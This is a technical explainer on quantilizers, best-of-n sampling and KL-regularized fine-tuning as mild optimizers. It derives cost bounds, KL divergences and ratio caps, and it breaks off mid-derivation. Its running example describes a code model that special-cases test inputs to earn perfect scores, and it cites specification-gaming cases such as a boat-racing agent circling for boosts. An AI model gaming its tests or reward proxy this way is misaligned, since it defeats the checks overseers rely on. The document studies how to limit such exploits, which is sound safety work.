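# Best-of-n sampling and KL-regularized fine-tuning as mild optimizers

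## Proxy scores, exploits and the quantilizer

Best-of-n sampling and KL-regularized fine-tuning both use an automatic score to get better outputs from a language model. Best-of-n sampling draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. KL-regularized fine-tuning trains the model towards high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Both are *mild optimizers*, procedures that seek higher scores but stop well short of the maximum. Stopping short is useful because the score is nearly always a proxy for something harder to measure, and searching hard for high scores tends to find outputs that score well for the wrong reason.

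Suppose a company uses a language model to write code and grades each program by the share of a test suite it passes. The model can read the tests. The task is hard, and of 1,000 programs, 990 are real attempts, only five of which pass every test. The other ten contain no working algorithm, just a list of the test inputs and their expected answers, and all ten get a perfect score. An engineer who keeps a top-scoring program has fifteen to choose from, and two thirds of them are worthless.

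The model whose outputs the engineer samples is the *base model*. The test score is the *proxy reward*, the number that the procedure optimizes. The *true reward* is the quality that the company wants, here whether the program works on inputs the tests don't include. A program that special-cases the tests is an *exploit*, an output that gets a high proxy reward without the quality that the proxy stands in for. Carey (2019) collects several real cases in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, including an agent for the boat-racing game Coastrunners that kept circling to hit the same boost and never finished the race.

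Any procedure that favours high scores changes how often each output appears. The usual measure of that change is the *KL divergence*. For each output, take the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its base-model probability, then average over the outputs that the new model produces. The unit is the nat. Lump the programs into two outcomes, 99% honest and 1% exploit, and suppose that some procedure raises exploits to 10%. The divergence is

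0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) = 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144 nats.

The divergence is 1.61 nats at 50% exploits and ln 100, or 4.61 nats, at 100%. Removing the exploits gives a divergence of only 0.01 nats, whereas even occasionally producing an output that the base model never produces makes it infinite.

### The quantilizer and its cost bound

Jessica Taylor developed the theory of one mild optimizer, the *quantilizer*, in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI and ethics. A quantilizer ranks the base model's outputs by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to the base model's probabilities. It is identical to the base model when q = 1 and approaches a maximizer over everything the base model might produce as q shrinks towards zero.

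P(y) is the base model's probability of an output y, and Q(y) is the quantilizer's. Outputs below the cut-off get probability zero. Outputs above it keep their relative frequencies but now make up the whole distribution instead of a fraction q of it, so each becomes 1/q times as likely. (If tied outputs straddle the cut-off, they share the remaining probability, so theirs is multiplied by a smaller factor.) A procedure's *ratio cap* is the largest factor by which it can raise any output's probability. For a quantilizer, the cap is 1/q.

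The cost bound follows directly. Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought of.

1. For every output, Q(y) ≤ P(y)/q.
2. Multiplying by a non-negative cost preserves the inequality: Q(y)c(y) ≤ P(y)c(y)/q.
3. Summing over all outputs, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base model's.

The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of the base model, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most a hundred times that of the base model. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's result, gives these figures. The proof doesn't use the proxy reward, so the bound holds however badly the proxy was chosen.

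The bound is exact in the coding example, where all ten exploits are among the top 100 programs. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore returns an exploit 10% of the time, which is ten times the base rate.

Taylor's second main result is that the q-quantilizer earns the highest expected proxy reward among all policies whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the base model's *for every non-negative cost function*. If a policy gives some output more than 1/q times its probability under the base model, it breaks this guarantee for a cost that falls on that output alone. Any policy that keeps the guarantee must therefore respect the 1/q cap on every output. Under that cap, a policy maximizes expected proxy reward by raising the best-scoring output's probability as far as the cap permits, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which happens after exactly the top fraction q of the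 base model's distribution.

The theorem assumes no knowledge of where the costs lie. An engineer who was already suspicious of perfect scores on this task could discard the fifteen perfect-scoring programs, draw from those just below them, and get no exploits. This would beat the quantilizer, but only because the engineer used information that the theorem does not assume.

The quantilizer limits optimization by base-model probability rather than by score. Satisficing, an older idea, accepts any action whose score is good enough. A test-suite exploit meets that standard, so a satisficer has no reason to avoid it, however rare it is. MIRI raises a more worrying version of the problem, in which a satisficing agent builds a maximizer because that is an effective way to reach its threshold. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if building a maximizer has very low probability under the base distribution.

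### Choosing q

A smaller q gives a higher expected proxy reward but a weaker guarantee. *Another view of quantilizers*, a follow-up post, expresses this tradeoff in terms of reward and connects it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. In the post's setup, the proxy reward overstates the true reward by at most k on average over base-model outputs, and an adversary picks the true reward within that limit. The best response is to use a quantilizer for some q, or to do nothing if no quantilizer can guarantee a positive result. A quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q.

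In the coding example, suppose the base model's programs pass 60% of the tests on average and the top tenth pass 95%. Suppose the score is accurate except for exploits, which score 1 but are worth 0. One program in a hundred is an exploit, so k = 0.01.

| q | Mean proxy reward | Share of exploits | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 0.60 | 1% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
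| 0.1 | 0.95 | 10% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 67% | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Going from the whole distribution to the top tenth is well worth it, but going on to the top hundredth gains 0.05 of proxy reward and loses more than half of the true reward. The best value of q depends on how quickly the proxy reward rises as q falls. If it barely rose, the base model would give the best guarantee, since selection would add risk and gain almost nothing. The calculation also needs a value for k, which someone has to estimate by properly checking a sample of base-model outputs.

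### What the guarantee assumes

The bound is 1/q times the base model's expected cost, so it is useful only if that cost is already low. If the base model writes a program that wipes the user's disk once in 100,000 attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer may do so once in 10,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on what is on the disk. If the base model special-cases the tests 20% of the time, the bound at q = 0.1 is 200%, so the quantilizer could special-case them every time without exceeding it.

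The cost also has to be non-negative. Carey splits the true reward into the explicit score and a hidden remainder, and assumes only that the remainder averages no worse than −k under the base distribution. If the remainder can be large in both directions, large gains may offset large losses in that average, and a quantilizer can keep the losses while discarding the gains. Carey proves that if the remainder has no upper or lower limit, exact imitation of the base distribution is the only strategy with any guarantee. If the losses are bounded but the gains are not, either full optimization or pure imitation gives the best guarantee, and a quantilizer in between does worse.

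When the hidden part can be at most c, Carey's version of the guarantee subtracts a further (1 − q)c/q, so even a modest upside weakens it. Suppose the tests can underrate a good program by up to 0.1, perhaps because a few of them are wrong. At q = 0.1 the extra term is 0.9, and the guaranteed true reward in the coding example falls from 0.85 to slightly below zero. Anyone who can audit outputs can avoid the extra term by averaging the overstatements without letting understatements offset them. The overstatement is a non-negative cost, so the original bound applies to it.

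When a quantilizer is used repeatedly and each use does separate damage, the total harm stays within 1/q times what the base model would do over the same number of uses. But harm can also depend on a combination, such as two pieces of code that are harmless alone but open a security hole together. Two independent draws from a 0.1-quantilizer can make a particular pair 100 times as likely as under the base model, and each further draw multiplies that limit by ten. This becomes a serious problem for long outputs and for agents that act over many steps.

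There is little direct experimental evidence on quantilizers. Carey tested them on three modified control tasks and games, each with a deliberately flawed proxy. In one, a simulated hopping robot got its proxy reward for leaning forward, while the true reward was for staying up and moving forward. Carey built the quantilizers by training networks to imitate the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations, and compared them with plain imitation and with reinforcement learning on the proxy. In all three tasks, reinforcement learning exploited the proxy and earned less true reward than the quantilizers. On the hopping robot, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but on the other two tasks, a car between two hills and a pinball game, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The theory offered a guarantee only for the pinball game.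 A network trained on a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations only approximates the distribution that the theorem covers, so the pinball result is weak evidence against the theory, but it is a reason to be cautious about implementations.

### Best-of-n and KL penalties as working versions

*Best-of-n* draws n outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. With n = 10, it returns an output from the top tenth about two-thirds of the time, and it makes no output more than ten times as likely as it was under the base model.

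A *KL penalty* acts during training. The objective is the proxy reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the base model, as Lambert describes for reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Lecture 10*. The exact optimum is the *tilted distribution*, which is the base distribution reweighted by exp(proxy reward / beta). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) derives this result and traces it through control theory to statistical physics.

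Like a quantilizer, each method starts from a model that someone already has reason to trust and moves away from it by a limited amount, which is set by n or beta instead of q. The link is close for best-of-n, since a practical quantilizer would also draw a batch of samples and rank them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) gives the safety argument for the KL penalty, which is that the divergence is high whenever the new policy gives substantial probability to an action that the base policy almost never takes, while other common distances can stay small. Raising an action's probability from 10% to 20% requires a divergence of at least 0.04 nats, while raising it from one in a million to 10% moves about the same amount of probability but requires at least 1.06 nats.

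Some people in the alignment community have concluded that the field arrived at quantilization by accident. In their view, a KL penalty against a pretrained model is a more elegant form of the same idea, since both limit how far optimization moves from a reasonably safe distribution, but developers added the penalty mostly because the text became incoherent without it. Developers can therefore drop it once the text stays coherent without it. They can also train in several stages and measure each stage's divergence from the model the previous stage produced. Each stage then makes only a small change and the outputs stay readable, while the total distance from the original model keeps growing.

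Others reply that this emphasizes the wrong part of the quantilizer. Many methods keep a policy close to a safe one, and Taylor's work added a worst-case theorem. If the only thing known about the cost is a bound on the base policy's expected cost, no other policy gets more proxy reward for the same protection. In the coding example, the 0.1-quantilizer over the full set of programs has a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, from the base model, and it returns exploits at most 10% of the time. A different procedure with the same divergence could return exploits about 64% of the time if it changed the base distribution only to favor exploits. Closeness in KL divergence alone therefore does not give the quantilizer's protection, and the theorem does not justify setting beta as though it were q.

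The same reply grants that best-of-n and ideal KL-constrained training are each optimal under their own criterion, similar in form to Taylor's. But practical reinforcement-learning algorithms, including the widely used PPO (proximal policy optimization), seem to have trouble reaching that ideal, which is the best proxy reward available at a given divergence.

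## Best-of-n sampling: the procedure and its guarantee

Best-of-n leaves the base model's weights alone and does all its work after a prompt arrives. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write it as a short algorithm:

1. Draw n outputs from the base model, each independent of the others.
2. Compute the proxy reward of every output.
3. Return the output with the highest proxy reward. (If several tie, pick one of them at random.)

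Each answer requires n generations and n scorings, and n is the only setting. Huang and colleagues point out that raising n makes the batch more likely to contain a good output, but also moves the result further from what the base model would have written.

### Percentiles, win rate and KL divergence

An output's *proxy percentile*, u, is the share of base-model outputs for the same prompt that score below it. Suppose for now that no two outputs tie and that no single output has a noticeable probability. One draw from the base model is then equally likely to land at any percentile from 0 to 1. Best-of-n returns the highest of n such draws. The highest is below u only when all n are, which happens with probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the returned output's percentile:

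n·u^(n−1)

The base model's density is 1 at every percentile, so the best-of-n density at percentile u is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output there. With n = 10, the factor is 10 at the 100th percentile, 3.9 at the 90th, 1 at about the 77th and 0.02 at the median. Best-of-n's density is the Beta(n, 1) density. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to locate the n at which true reward peaks, and gives similar conditions for two randomized variants, soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson.

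Averaging u over this density gives a mean percentile of n/(n+1). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) explains this result without calculus. Suppose we draw n + 1 outputs from the base model, give n of them to best-of-n and keep one as the base model's own answer. Each output is equally likely to score highest, so the base model's answer wins with probability 1/(n+1). The mean percentile is therefore also a *win rate*, the probability that the returned output scores higher on the proxy than a fresh base-model output.

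For the KL divergence, take the logarithm of the factor n·u^(n−1), which is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and average it over the outputs that best-of-n returns. The average of ln u is −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | Mean proxy percentile | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.40 |
| 19 | 0.950 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 5.91 |

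Neither formula depends on the base model, the prompt or the proxy, so an engineer can calculate the divergence before sampling. With fine-tuning, the engineer has to estimate it afterwards. The divergence also grows slowly with n, adding only about 2.3 nats from 100 draws to 1,000, so a modest KL divergence can correspond to a very large n.

### When outputs repeat

Beirami and colleagues showed that the KL formula is only an upper bound for a language model, which has discrete outputs, though many papers have treated it as exact. With outputs ranked by score, let F(y) be the probability that a base-model draw ranks no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it ranks strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n. When y is a common output, several of the n draws may be copies of it, and the extra copies do not move the distribution.

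In their simplest example, the base model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. The divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n gets, while the formula grows without limit. The divergence is also bounded in the coding example from the previous section if the 1,000 programs are the base model's only possible outputs and are equally likely. With enough draws, best-of-n picks at random among the fifteen programs with perfect scores, so its divergence levels off at ln(1,000/15), or 4.20 nats, whereas the formula gives 8.21 nats at n = 10,000.

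For long outputs the error is usually negligible. If no output has probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is 0.0005 nats for n = 16 and δ = one in a million. Short factual answers are different. With Google's Gemma 9B model and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula clearly too high at n of about 20. They propose a replacement that uses ε, the base model's probability of the output that best-of-n actually returned:

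(1 − ε)^n × [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − (1 − ε)^n) × ln[(1 − (1 − ε)^n)/ε]

This is close to the old formula when nε is small and close to ln(1/ε) when nε is large. Its value varies from run to run, so an engineer should average it over several runs. The average is conjectured never to fall below the true divergence. This is unproven, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests support it.

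The old formula is safe to use for limiting drift, because the real divergence is never larger than the formula's value. But when methods are compared at equal KL, the formula makes best-of-n look worse than it is. The win rate n/(n+1) is also an upper bound when outputs can tie. In the two-output example, where a tie counts as half a win, the actual win rate levels off at 0.75 as n grows.

### The ratio cap

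Best-of-n can return an output y only if at least one of the n draws produced it. Each draw does so with probability P(y). The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*), so

probability that best-of-n returns y ≤ n·P(y).

Best-of-n sampling is therefore at most n times as likely as the base model to produce any given output. By the same steps as for the quantilizer, its expected cost is at most n times the base model's, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The argument holds even if outputs tie or repeat.

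Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, give an exact expression that shows when best-of-n comes close to the cap. They write the probability of returning y as P(y) multiplied by two factors:

F(y)^(n−1) × [1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)], where r = F⁻(y)/F(y).

The first factor is at most 1 and shrinks quickly for low-ranked outputs. The bracket has n terms, each at most 1, and its sum approaches n when y is individually rare. Only outputs that are both rare and ranked near the top get close to an n-fold increase, and exploits are often both. In the coding example, best-of-10 returns an exploit 9.4% of the time, just under the 10% limit.

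The quantilizer's guarantee on true reward also applies to best-of-n sampling, with a deduction of nk instead of k/q, provided that k counts the error as zero wherever the proxy understates true reward. With k = 0.01, the deduction is 0.10 at n = 10 and 1.00 at n = 100. For a reward that runs from 0 to 1, a deduction of 1.00 makes the guarantee uninformative. More computing power allows a larger n but does not reduce the deduction.

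Huang and colleagues start instead from the proxy's mean squared error, which someone who has fitted a reward model by regression is more likely to know. If that error is ε² on base-model outputs, the cap makes it at most nε² on the outputs that best-of-n returns, so the average error is at most √n·ε. For a proxy with a root-mean-square error of 0.1, this bound is 0.32 at n = 10 and 1.00 at n = 100. They also construct cases in which the loss of true reward rises as the square root of n, up to logarithmic factors, so the growth isn't just slack in the proof. In the coding example, the nk version is tighter for any n below 100 because the errors there are rare but total.

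### Best-of-n and a quantilizer at the same percentile

People often describe best-of-n as approximately a quantilizer because the two can have the same cap. We can test the approximation by setting both to a mean proxy percentile of 0.95. A quantilizer draws evenly from the top fraction q, so its mean percentile is 1 − q/2, which equals 0.95 when q = 0.1. Best-of-n has a mean percentile of n/(n+1), which equals 0.95 when n = 19.

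| | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Best-of-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean proxy percentile | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| Ratio cap | 10 | 19 |
| Outputs from below the top tenth | 0% | 13.5% |
| Outputs from the top hundredth | 10% | 17.4% |

Best-of-19 has a lower KL divergence than the quantilizer, but its worst-case cost is almost twice as high. The quantilizer discards everything below the 90th percentile and raises the probability of everything above it by the same factor of 10. Best-of-19 still returns some outputs from below the 90th percentile, so to reach the same average percentile it must favor the very top more strongly, raising probabilities there by up to a factor of 19. KL divergence uses the logarithm of the increase, so a factor of 19 contributes only 0.64 nats more than a factor of 10, while a cost bound grows in proportion to the factor itself.

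The same pattern holds for higher targets. As the target percentile approaches 1, the cap for best-of-n approaches twice the quantilizer's, while its divergence is lower by an amount that approaches 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31 nats. With a cap of 10 for both, the quantilizer reaches a mean percentile of 0.95 and best-of-10 reaches 0.91. So "approximately a quantilizer" accurately describes the form of the guarantee, but best-of-n achieves less proxy reward for the same protection. The difference matters most when the harmful outputs are the top-scoring ones.

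The quantilizer can even need fewer draws than best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues analyse rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing until an output's score clears a threshold. If a fraction w of base-model outputs clear it, the procedure is a quantilizer with q = w and takes 1/w draws on average. At w = 0.1 it takes ten draws on average, while best-of-n needs 19 to reach the same mean percentile. However, setting the threshold requires knowing where the top tenth begins for each prompt. With one fixed threshold for all prompts, the ratio cap is 10,000 on a hard prompt where only one output in 10,000 clears the threshold.

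Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, avoid the threshold by drawing a batch and picking at random from its top fraction, for example from the best ten of 100. In the union bound, each of the 100 draws may produce y, but a copy in the top ten has only a one-in-ten chance of selection, so the cap is 100/10 = 10. The mean percentile is 0.946, close to the ideal quantilizer's 0.95. The method takes 100 generations per answer, but enlarging the batch doesn't raise the cap as long as the selected fraction stays the same.

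### Only the ranking matters

Best-of-n depends only on how the proxy reward ranks the sampled outputs. Multiplying every reward by 1,000, or applying any other strictly increasing function, doesn't change which output is selected. KL-regularized fine-tuning also depends on the size of the rewards, so doubling them all has the same effect as halving beta.

Best-of-n depends only on how the scores rank, so a program that tricks the grader into reporting a score of a million is no likelier to win than one that scores just above the best honest attempt. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that depending on rank alone makes a method more robust to exploits. It can't help much against an exploit that outranks everything else in the batch. It also discards information in ordinary cases, because the top draw wins whether it leads by a wide margin or by less than the noise in the score.

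Sriraman and Block argue that squared error is the wrong way to judge a proxy if only the ranking matters. They instead measure how often the proxy and the true reward rank two outputs sampled from the base model differently. Developers usually train reward models on such comparisons. Proxy errors reduce the true win rate by at most about n times this disagreement rate. Sriraman and Block also prove that, among all methods that can only sample and score, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for true win rate up to a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues had earlier found that best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable expected true reward, even with the best choice of n.

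The two results are compatible because one concerns win rate and the other concerns expected reward. A win rate counts a program that wipes a disk as one lost comparison, the same as a program slightly clumsier than its rival. Sriraman and Block note that the earlier negative results depend on rare outputs with large reward differences, which barely affect a win rate. Win rate is a reasonable measure for choosing between two styles of chat response, but expected reward is better for rare, severe failures, and the case for best-of-n is weaker on that measure.

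### Best-of-n as a KL-regularized optimum

The tilted distribution, which is the exact optimum under a KL penalty, multiplies each output's base-model probability by exp(reward / beta). Suppose the reward is ln u, the logarithm of the proxy percentile, and beta is 1/(n − 1). The multiplier is then exp((n − 1) ln u) = u^(n−1), which is the best-of-n density apart from the constant n. Best-of-10 is therefore exactly what ideal KL-penalized training would produce with log-percentile as the reward and beta set to 1/9. Sessa and colleagues derive this link and observe that a logarithmic reward does more to steer away from bad outputs than to pick among good ones. Falling from the 2nd percentile to the 1st lowers the reward by ln 2, the same amount as falling from the top to the median.

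Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, looked for the distribution with the highest win rate at each level of KL divergence. The win rate is the mean percentile, so the reward here is the percentile u, and the optimum weights the base distribution by exp(c·u) for some constant c. Best-of-n comes close to this optimum. The gap in win rate is largest at n = 2, where it is less than one percentage point, and shrinks as n grows. At a mean percentile of 0.95, the optimum has c = 20 and a divergence of 1.996 nats, while best-of-19 has a divergence of 1.997. Gui and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is essentially what reinforcement learning from human feedback would learn after a particular monotone transformation of the reward.

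The optimum for KL divergence has a ratio cap of about 20, which is slightly worse than best-of-19 and twice the quantilizer's. Being nearly optimal in this sense is therefore not evidence of good worst-case protection. The theorem's win rate is also defined relative to a given judge. When that judge is a proxy, a method that efficiently finds high-ranking outputs will also efficiently find high-ranking exploits. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that the effectiveness of best-of-n depends critically on the quality of the proxy.

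### Distilling best-of-n into the weights

Generating n outputs for every answer takes a lot of compute when a model handles heavy traffic. The alternative is to train a model to produce in one draw what best-of-n would have returned. BOND (Best-of-N Distillation) does this by reducing the KL divergence between the trained model and the best-of-n distribution in both directions. The training step is supervised fine-tuning on best-of-n winners for one direction and reinforcement learning with the log-percentile as the reward for the other. BOND estimates the percentile by comparing an output with a small set of base-model draws, 16 per prompt in a summarization experiment.

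Distilling best-of-n directly is awkward when n is large, because each winner requires n generations and raising an estimated percentile to the power n − 1 magnifies its errors. Sessa and colleagues therefore distil best-of-2 in rounds. Taking the best of two draws from a best-of-2 model is the same as taking the best of four from the original, a third round gives best-of-8, and so on. Their practical version, J-BOND, repeatedly distils best-of-2 from a copy of the model that is slowly updated toward the one in training. On Gemma 7B, it achieved higher proxy reward at a given divergence than standard reinforcement learning at any of four KL penalties (beta from 0.001 to 1).

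The J-BOND paper describes it as an advantage that the method does not require choosing a regularization strength in advance. During training, the reward kept improving while the divergence from the original model rose steadily. This is a drawback for anyone relying on a cap, because the cap then depends on the length of training, as it depends on n in best-of-n. Ten rounds that each reproduced best-of-2 perfectly would amount to best-of-1,024, with a cap of 1,024.

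Even one round of distillation loses the automatic guarantee. The union bound works because every output that best-of-n returns is one of n samples from the base model. A distilled model generates outputs directly, so it can make one of them far more than n times as likely as under the base model. The training loss can miss this because it is an average. Suppose best-of-n produces some harmful output once in a million answers and the distilled model produces it once in a thousand, with all other outputs in the right proportions. The harmful output is then a thousand times as common, but the distilled model's divergence from best-of-n is only 0.006 nats, and the divergence in the other direction is 0.001 nats, both of which would suggest excellent imitation.

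Gui and colleagues found a less severe failure of imitation. They drew eight outputs per prompt from Pythia-2.8b, a small open model that they had already fine-tuned on dialogue or summarization, and trained on the best and worst of each eight. One of their objectives fixed only the ratio between the probabilities of the best and worst outputs, so the model could satisfy it by making both less likely, as long as the worst fell further. Much of the freed probability went to very long responses. Supervised fine-tuning on the best outputs alone barely improved on the starting model. Combining the two objectives gave high win rates with much less change in length. The same reward model ranked the outputs and judged the results, so these experiments test how well a model can imitate best-of-n, but not what happens when the reward model is wrong.

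Estimated KL divergence was a poor guide to the changes in length, so a low estimate isn't enough to show that a distilled model has stayed close to its target. An engineer who can run both the distilled model and the base model can check more directly. For each output, the engineer divides the distilled model's probability by the base model's and discards the output if the ratio exceeds n. This caps the ratio for the filtered model at n divided by the share of outputs that pass, or about 1.05n if 95% pass. The check takes one scoring pass through the base model per candidate instead of n generations.

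## Fine-tuning with a KL penalty: the procedure and its guarantee

KL-regularized fine-tuning also changes the model's weights, but it doesn't need batches of n outputs or a ranking. It needs a proxy reward and one coefficient, beta. Training repeats four steps:

1. Give the current model a prompt and let it write an output.
2. Compute the output's proxy reward.
3. Divide the output's probability under the current model by its probability under the base model, take the logarithm, multiply by beta, and subtract the result from the proxy reward.
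4. Adjust the weights so that outputs with a high adjusted reward become more likely.

An output that is now 100 times as likely as it was under the base model loses 4.6 × beta in step 3. Averaged over the current model's outputs, the subtracted amount is beta times the KL divergence, so training aims to maximize

expected proxy reward − beta × KL divergence from the base model.

### The tilted distribution

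For a single prompt, let P(y) be the base model's probability of output y, π(y) its probability under the model in training, and r(y) its proxy reward. The tilted distribution is

P*(y) = P(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) / Z,

where Z is the sum of P(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the best possible result of training, for the following reason:

1. Rearranging the definition gives r(y) = beta × ln Z + beta × ln[P*(y)/P(y)].
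2. Put this into the objective and average over the outputs of π. The objective becomes beta × ln Z + beta × average of (ln[P*(y)/P(y)] − ln[π(y)/P(y)]).
3. P(y) cancels, which leaves beta × ln Z − beta × KL(π‖P*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals P*. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove the matching result for a fixed KL budget. The policy with the highest expected proxy reward within the budget is a tilted distribution, with beta chosen so that the divergence equals the budget. Step 3 also implies that a policy with the same divergence from the base model as the tilted distribution, but ε less expected proxy reward, has a divergence of ε/beta from the tilted distribution.

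Z is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it for a real model. It cancels when comparing two outputs a and b:

P*(a)/P*(b) = P(a)/P(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/beta).

In a simplified version of the coding example, every honest program passes 60% of the tests, every exploit passes all of them, and 1% of the base model's programs are exploits.

| Beta | Factor on the odds of an exploit | Share of exploits | KL divergence (nats) |
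|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 36% | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 2,981 | 97% | 4.32 |

Halving beta squares the factor, so lowering beta from 0.2 to 0.1 and then to 0.05 takes the model from cheating often enough to be a nuisance to cheating almost all the time.

### The base model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that the tilted distribution has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales. The base model is the prior, exp(r/beta) is the likelihood, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With beta = 1, the tilted distribution is exactly the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. With beta = 0.5, the likelihood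 is squared, as though two independent judges had both found the text inoffensive.

On this reading, the KL penalty is part of the definition of the problem, and training is an approximate way to solve it. Anyone who knows the maximum reward can instead sample from the tilted distribution exactly, by drawing outputs from the base model and accepting each with probability exp((r − maximum)/beta). In the simplified coding example with beta = 0.1, this takes about 36 draws per accepted program.

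Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to separate two kinds of failure: choosing the wrong target distribution and approximating the right one badly. Exploits are failures of the first kind. A perfect test score is treated as strong evidence that a program is good, even if the program special-cases the tests and the score is therefore no evidence at all. Bayes' rule cannot correct this wrong likelihood. They acknowledge that models can exploit their reward models, and that the Bayesian view offers little help with choosing settings such as beta.

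Some alignment researchers doubt that the base distribution deserves this status. They argue that the best answer to a question isn't random, so a model should often converge on a single output, and that a developer who wants varied samples should reward variety directly. They value the penalty mainly because it keeps the policy from changing faster than the reward model can follow. Others reply that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on questions as hard as whether a model is telling the truth. In that case, staying close to existing data is an important protection against bad feedback, and the result at least has a clear meaning, since it is the base model's distribution conditioned on the feedback.

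### Collapse onto a few outputs

Without the penalty, the objective is only the expected proxy reward, so the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. If a single output scores highest, the best policy produces it every time. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward. They cite cases from translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation in which text became less fluent, less varied and more repetitive. In one demonstration, a model received its full reward for a single mention of Paris but learned to mention Paris as often as possible.

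A KL penalty also helps when the reward is flawed. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that policies trained with PPO on an ordinary reward model performed much better with a KL penalty than without one.

But the penalty prevents collapse only if beta is large enough compared with the differences in reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that at a low beta the tilted distribution is itself collapsed. With beta = 0.001, if one output scores 0.1 higher than another, the tilt multiplies its probability relative to the other by e^100, or about 10^43. An algorithm that ends up with one answer in such a case has optimized the objective correctly.

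The penalty can also stay low when the fine-tuned model stops producing most of what the base model wrote, because outputs it no longer produces add nothing to the KL divergence. Keeping only a tenth of the base distribution's probability gives a divergence of 2.3 nats, whichever tenth is kept. *ARMOR* (2026) attributes a failure in long training runs to this property. In these runs, a policy can settle on a few shortcuts that the base model already had and lose its other ways of reasoning without incurring a high penalty.

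When two outputs have equal rewards, no value of beta changes their relative frequency. The full coding example has ten exploits and five honest programs with perfect scores, so exploits are always twice as common as honest perfect programs. As beta approaches zero, the share of exploits among all outputs approaches two thirds, the same limit as for best-of-n. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies training against an automatic checker, makes the general point that a KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. The penalty does not depend on which of the accepted answers are correct.

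A strong penalty therefore preserves the base model's mix of accepted answers, good or bad. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty reduced the share of exploits among accepted answers by about ten percentage points. Raising beta to 0.3 cancelled that improvement, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. In the planning tasks of *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), output diversity kept declining without a penalty, while a penalty preserved some of it but lowered training accuracy. The paper concludes that this tradeoff is worthwhile when the base model is already capable, but that the penalty may hinder learning when the model is weak.

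### A KL budget is not a ratio cap

Best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by at most n, and the quantilizer by at most 1/q, but a KL budget sets no such cap. Raising an output's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand multiplies it by a million, but adds only 0.013 nats of KL divergence if the other outputs keep their relative proportions, because the new probability is still small. Under any KL budget above zero, a policy can multiply an output's probability by any factor, however large, if the output is rare enough to begin with.

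If the reward has a maximum, a fixed beta caps how much any output's probability can rise, but only for the exact tilted distribution. Z is at least exp(mean reward/beta), so no output's probability rises by more than a factor of exp((maximum − mean)/beta). With a mean of 0.6 and a maximum of 1, this factor is about 55 at beta = 0.1. At beta = 0.01 it is about 2 × 10^17, which is too large to offer any protection.

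A KL budget limits the total probability of exploits. Let p be that probability under the base model and x the probability under the fine-tuned model.

1. Divide the outputs into exploits and everything else. The full divergence equals the divergence between the two-way splits (x against p) plus the average divergence within the two groups.
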